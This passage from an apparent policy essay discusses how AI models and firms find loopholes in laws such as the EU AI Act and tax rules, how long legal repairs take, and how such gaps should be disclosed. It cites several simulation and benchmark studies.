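Under the invented statute described earlier, a firm could sell an untested model by adding a little training to a university's model. A narrow patch might ban the sale of modified university models, but a company could then start from a model that someone else had published. The gap would remain because the statute would still treat each modification separately.

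The patches had some effect, though loopholes remained. In most of the five systems, the best score came early and later plans earned less. By the last round, none of the six plans passed in four of the systems, and only one passed in the airline system.

But the experiment doesn't test for overreach. A system with 58 patches might stop abusive plans by stopping almost everything, and Liu and colleagues don't report whether an honest drug company could still operate under the final rules. Also, an AI model wrote the patches, and a skilled drafter who looked for the mechanism might have needed fewer.

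Higher penalties weren't a substitute for better rules. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first successful loophole, but it still found most of the known ones. Similarly, heavier fines under the AI Act wouldn't apply to an exempt developer.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) compared several kinds of repair in a simulated market of 80 firms. The firms learn which strategies are profitable and copy successful competitors. The study measured the share of firms that stayed just inside the legal limit and scored each market for harm to consumers.

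| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rules | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise, machine-readable, fixed rules | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rules that the regulator updates | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Updates, randomised audits and an outcome-based backstop | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Updating the rules reduced harm slightly but did almost nothing to keep firms away from the limit. Most of the improvement came from the backstop, which let the regulator intervene when it saw signs of harm, even if a firm had met the formal rule. In a separate test by He, removing the backstop raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element from audits raised it only to 0.179.

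The model's results support only limited conclusions because the profits and harms attached to each strategy were assumed, not estimated from a real industry. Even the best design only brought harm back to about the level under vague rules, and firms used the strategy labelled "loophole shift" slightly more often than before.

Still, the simulation points to a possible drawback of machine-readable law. If regulators can check a rule automatically, firms can also search it automatically for gaps. Drafters who publish an encoded version of an AI law should probably pair it with a power that depends on outcomes, such as the Commission's power to designate models as posing systemic risk.

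### How long a legal repair takes

A software company can often ship a fix within days, but many users install updates late and remain unprotected until they do. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call this delay the "patch gap" and point out that the patch itself gives attackers "a roadmap to the bug".

A legal amendment has the same problem for longer, because legislators debate it in public and anyone can read about the gap months before the new rule takes effect. The EU's AI Act had been in force for almost two years when the Digital Omnibus amended it.

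Agencies can move faster than legislatures, though not as fast as software companies. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes US export limits on AI chips. After the government restricted chips with fast connections in 2022, Nvidia designed new ones to stay within the limits. The government tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia designed another chip, and a new licensing scheme followed in 2025.

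Some repairs take decades. In 1974 the IRS issued a ruling that looked unfavourable to taxpayers. The accounting firm PwC later combined it with another tax rule to help companies bring foreign cash into the US without paying tax. Blair-Stanek and colleagues report that the IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the scheme came to light. Bloomberg Tax notes that it can take years even to settle whether a novel tax shelter is lawful, and so whether there is a gap to repair.

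*Can we rely on law* argues that AI could help either legislators or the firms they regulate. Legislators control the timetable, so they can spend months privately searching a draft for gaps with the best available model, and governments may get access to stronger models than the public has. But firms adopt new tools faster, know more about their own plans than regulators do, and may need only one successful loophole. The essay predicts that firms will gain the advantage unless legal institutions change.

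The arithmetic in *Shelter Check* supports searching for gaps before a law passes, but that advantage is temporary. Once the text is public, a firm can also concentrate on the new provisions and check the same 100,000 pairs, possibly with a newer model. Somebody should therefore repeat the search after the law takes effect. The yearly review of definitions that California's SB 53 requires would be a convenient time to do it.

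Repeated searches would help most where an official can act on the results. For example, the Commission could clarify who is responsible for a model built by several firms by changing its own guidelines, but it can't add an article to the AI Act. Legislators could decide in advance which definitions and thresholds an agency may adjust and which changes need a vote.

### Who should hear about a gap first

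Someone who finds a gap has to decide whether to publish it before anyone closes it. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the developer privately, wait for a fix and then publish. In law, the repair may be up to an agency, a government or hundreds of legislators, and most of them work in public.

The IRS publishes a list of abusive transactions, and taxpayers who use one must report it or face penalties. As a compromise, the descriptions identify suspect arrangements but leave out details needed to carry them out. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* took 29 of its 36 schemes from this list, and an expert needed at least nine hours to construct and verify each one.

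There is some evidence that leaving details out of public descriptions of a scheme makes it harder for models to reconstruct. The researchers removed one step from a scheme and asked models to supply it. The best result was slightly more than half of the missing steps, although the models had almost certainly seen the public descriptions during training. The researchers suggest that the models remembered so little partly because those descriptions are deliberately vague. This protection will weaken as models get better at working out the missing steps.

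Researchers have adopted similar limits on their own work:

- *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* made five of its 36 schemes public and shared all of them with IRS researchers. Other researchers can see the rest if they agree to use them only to fight tax avoidance.
- Sadler and Sherburn planted flaws in statutes so that they didn't have to test models on real ones.
- Liu and colleagues released their simulated rule systems but withheld detailed plans that could work against rules still in force.
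- The researchers who studied German law published only gaps that they believed would not cause serious harm.

These precautions depend on the judgement of whoever finds the gap, and a firm that plans to use a gap has no reason to tell anyone about it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed in 2022 that taxpayers should have to report any strategy they found with an AI tool that isn't available to the public. They excluded public tools so that ordinary legal research wouldn't trigger the duty. But o1-preview was a public product when it produced its new scheme, so their rule wouldn't have covered it. A better rule would base the duty on what the strategy does, whichever tool found it.

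How to disclose a gap in AI law depends on the kind of gap. If a firm could exploit it deliberately and an agency could close it quickly, the finder should tell the agency first and agree on a date for publication. Without a date, officials could ignore the gap while a few well-informed firms used it. If the repair needs legislation, secrecy can't last, because legislators have to explain why they are changing the law. The finder could then identify the provisions and the bad outcome without publishing a working plan for exploiting the gap.

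There is less reason to keep a gap secret when the chain forms without anyone trying to avoid the rules. Publishing the gap could help the people in the chain, because a firm that adapts a university's model would learn that nobody had tested it. A less careful company might also learn what it could get away with, but the public is already exposed whether or not the gap is published.

Regulators could also adapt the IRS list. An AI authority could publish combinations of exemptions that concern it and require anyone who relies on such a combination to send a short notice. The developer would stay exempt from other duties. Tax authorities can enforce their list partly because taxpayers already file returns, whereas an exempt AI developer may file nothing. Legislators would therefore have to create the duty to notify and decide whether it applies to a student who publishes a model as well as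 to a company.
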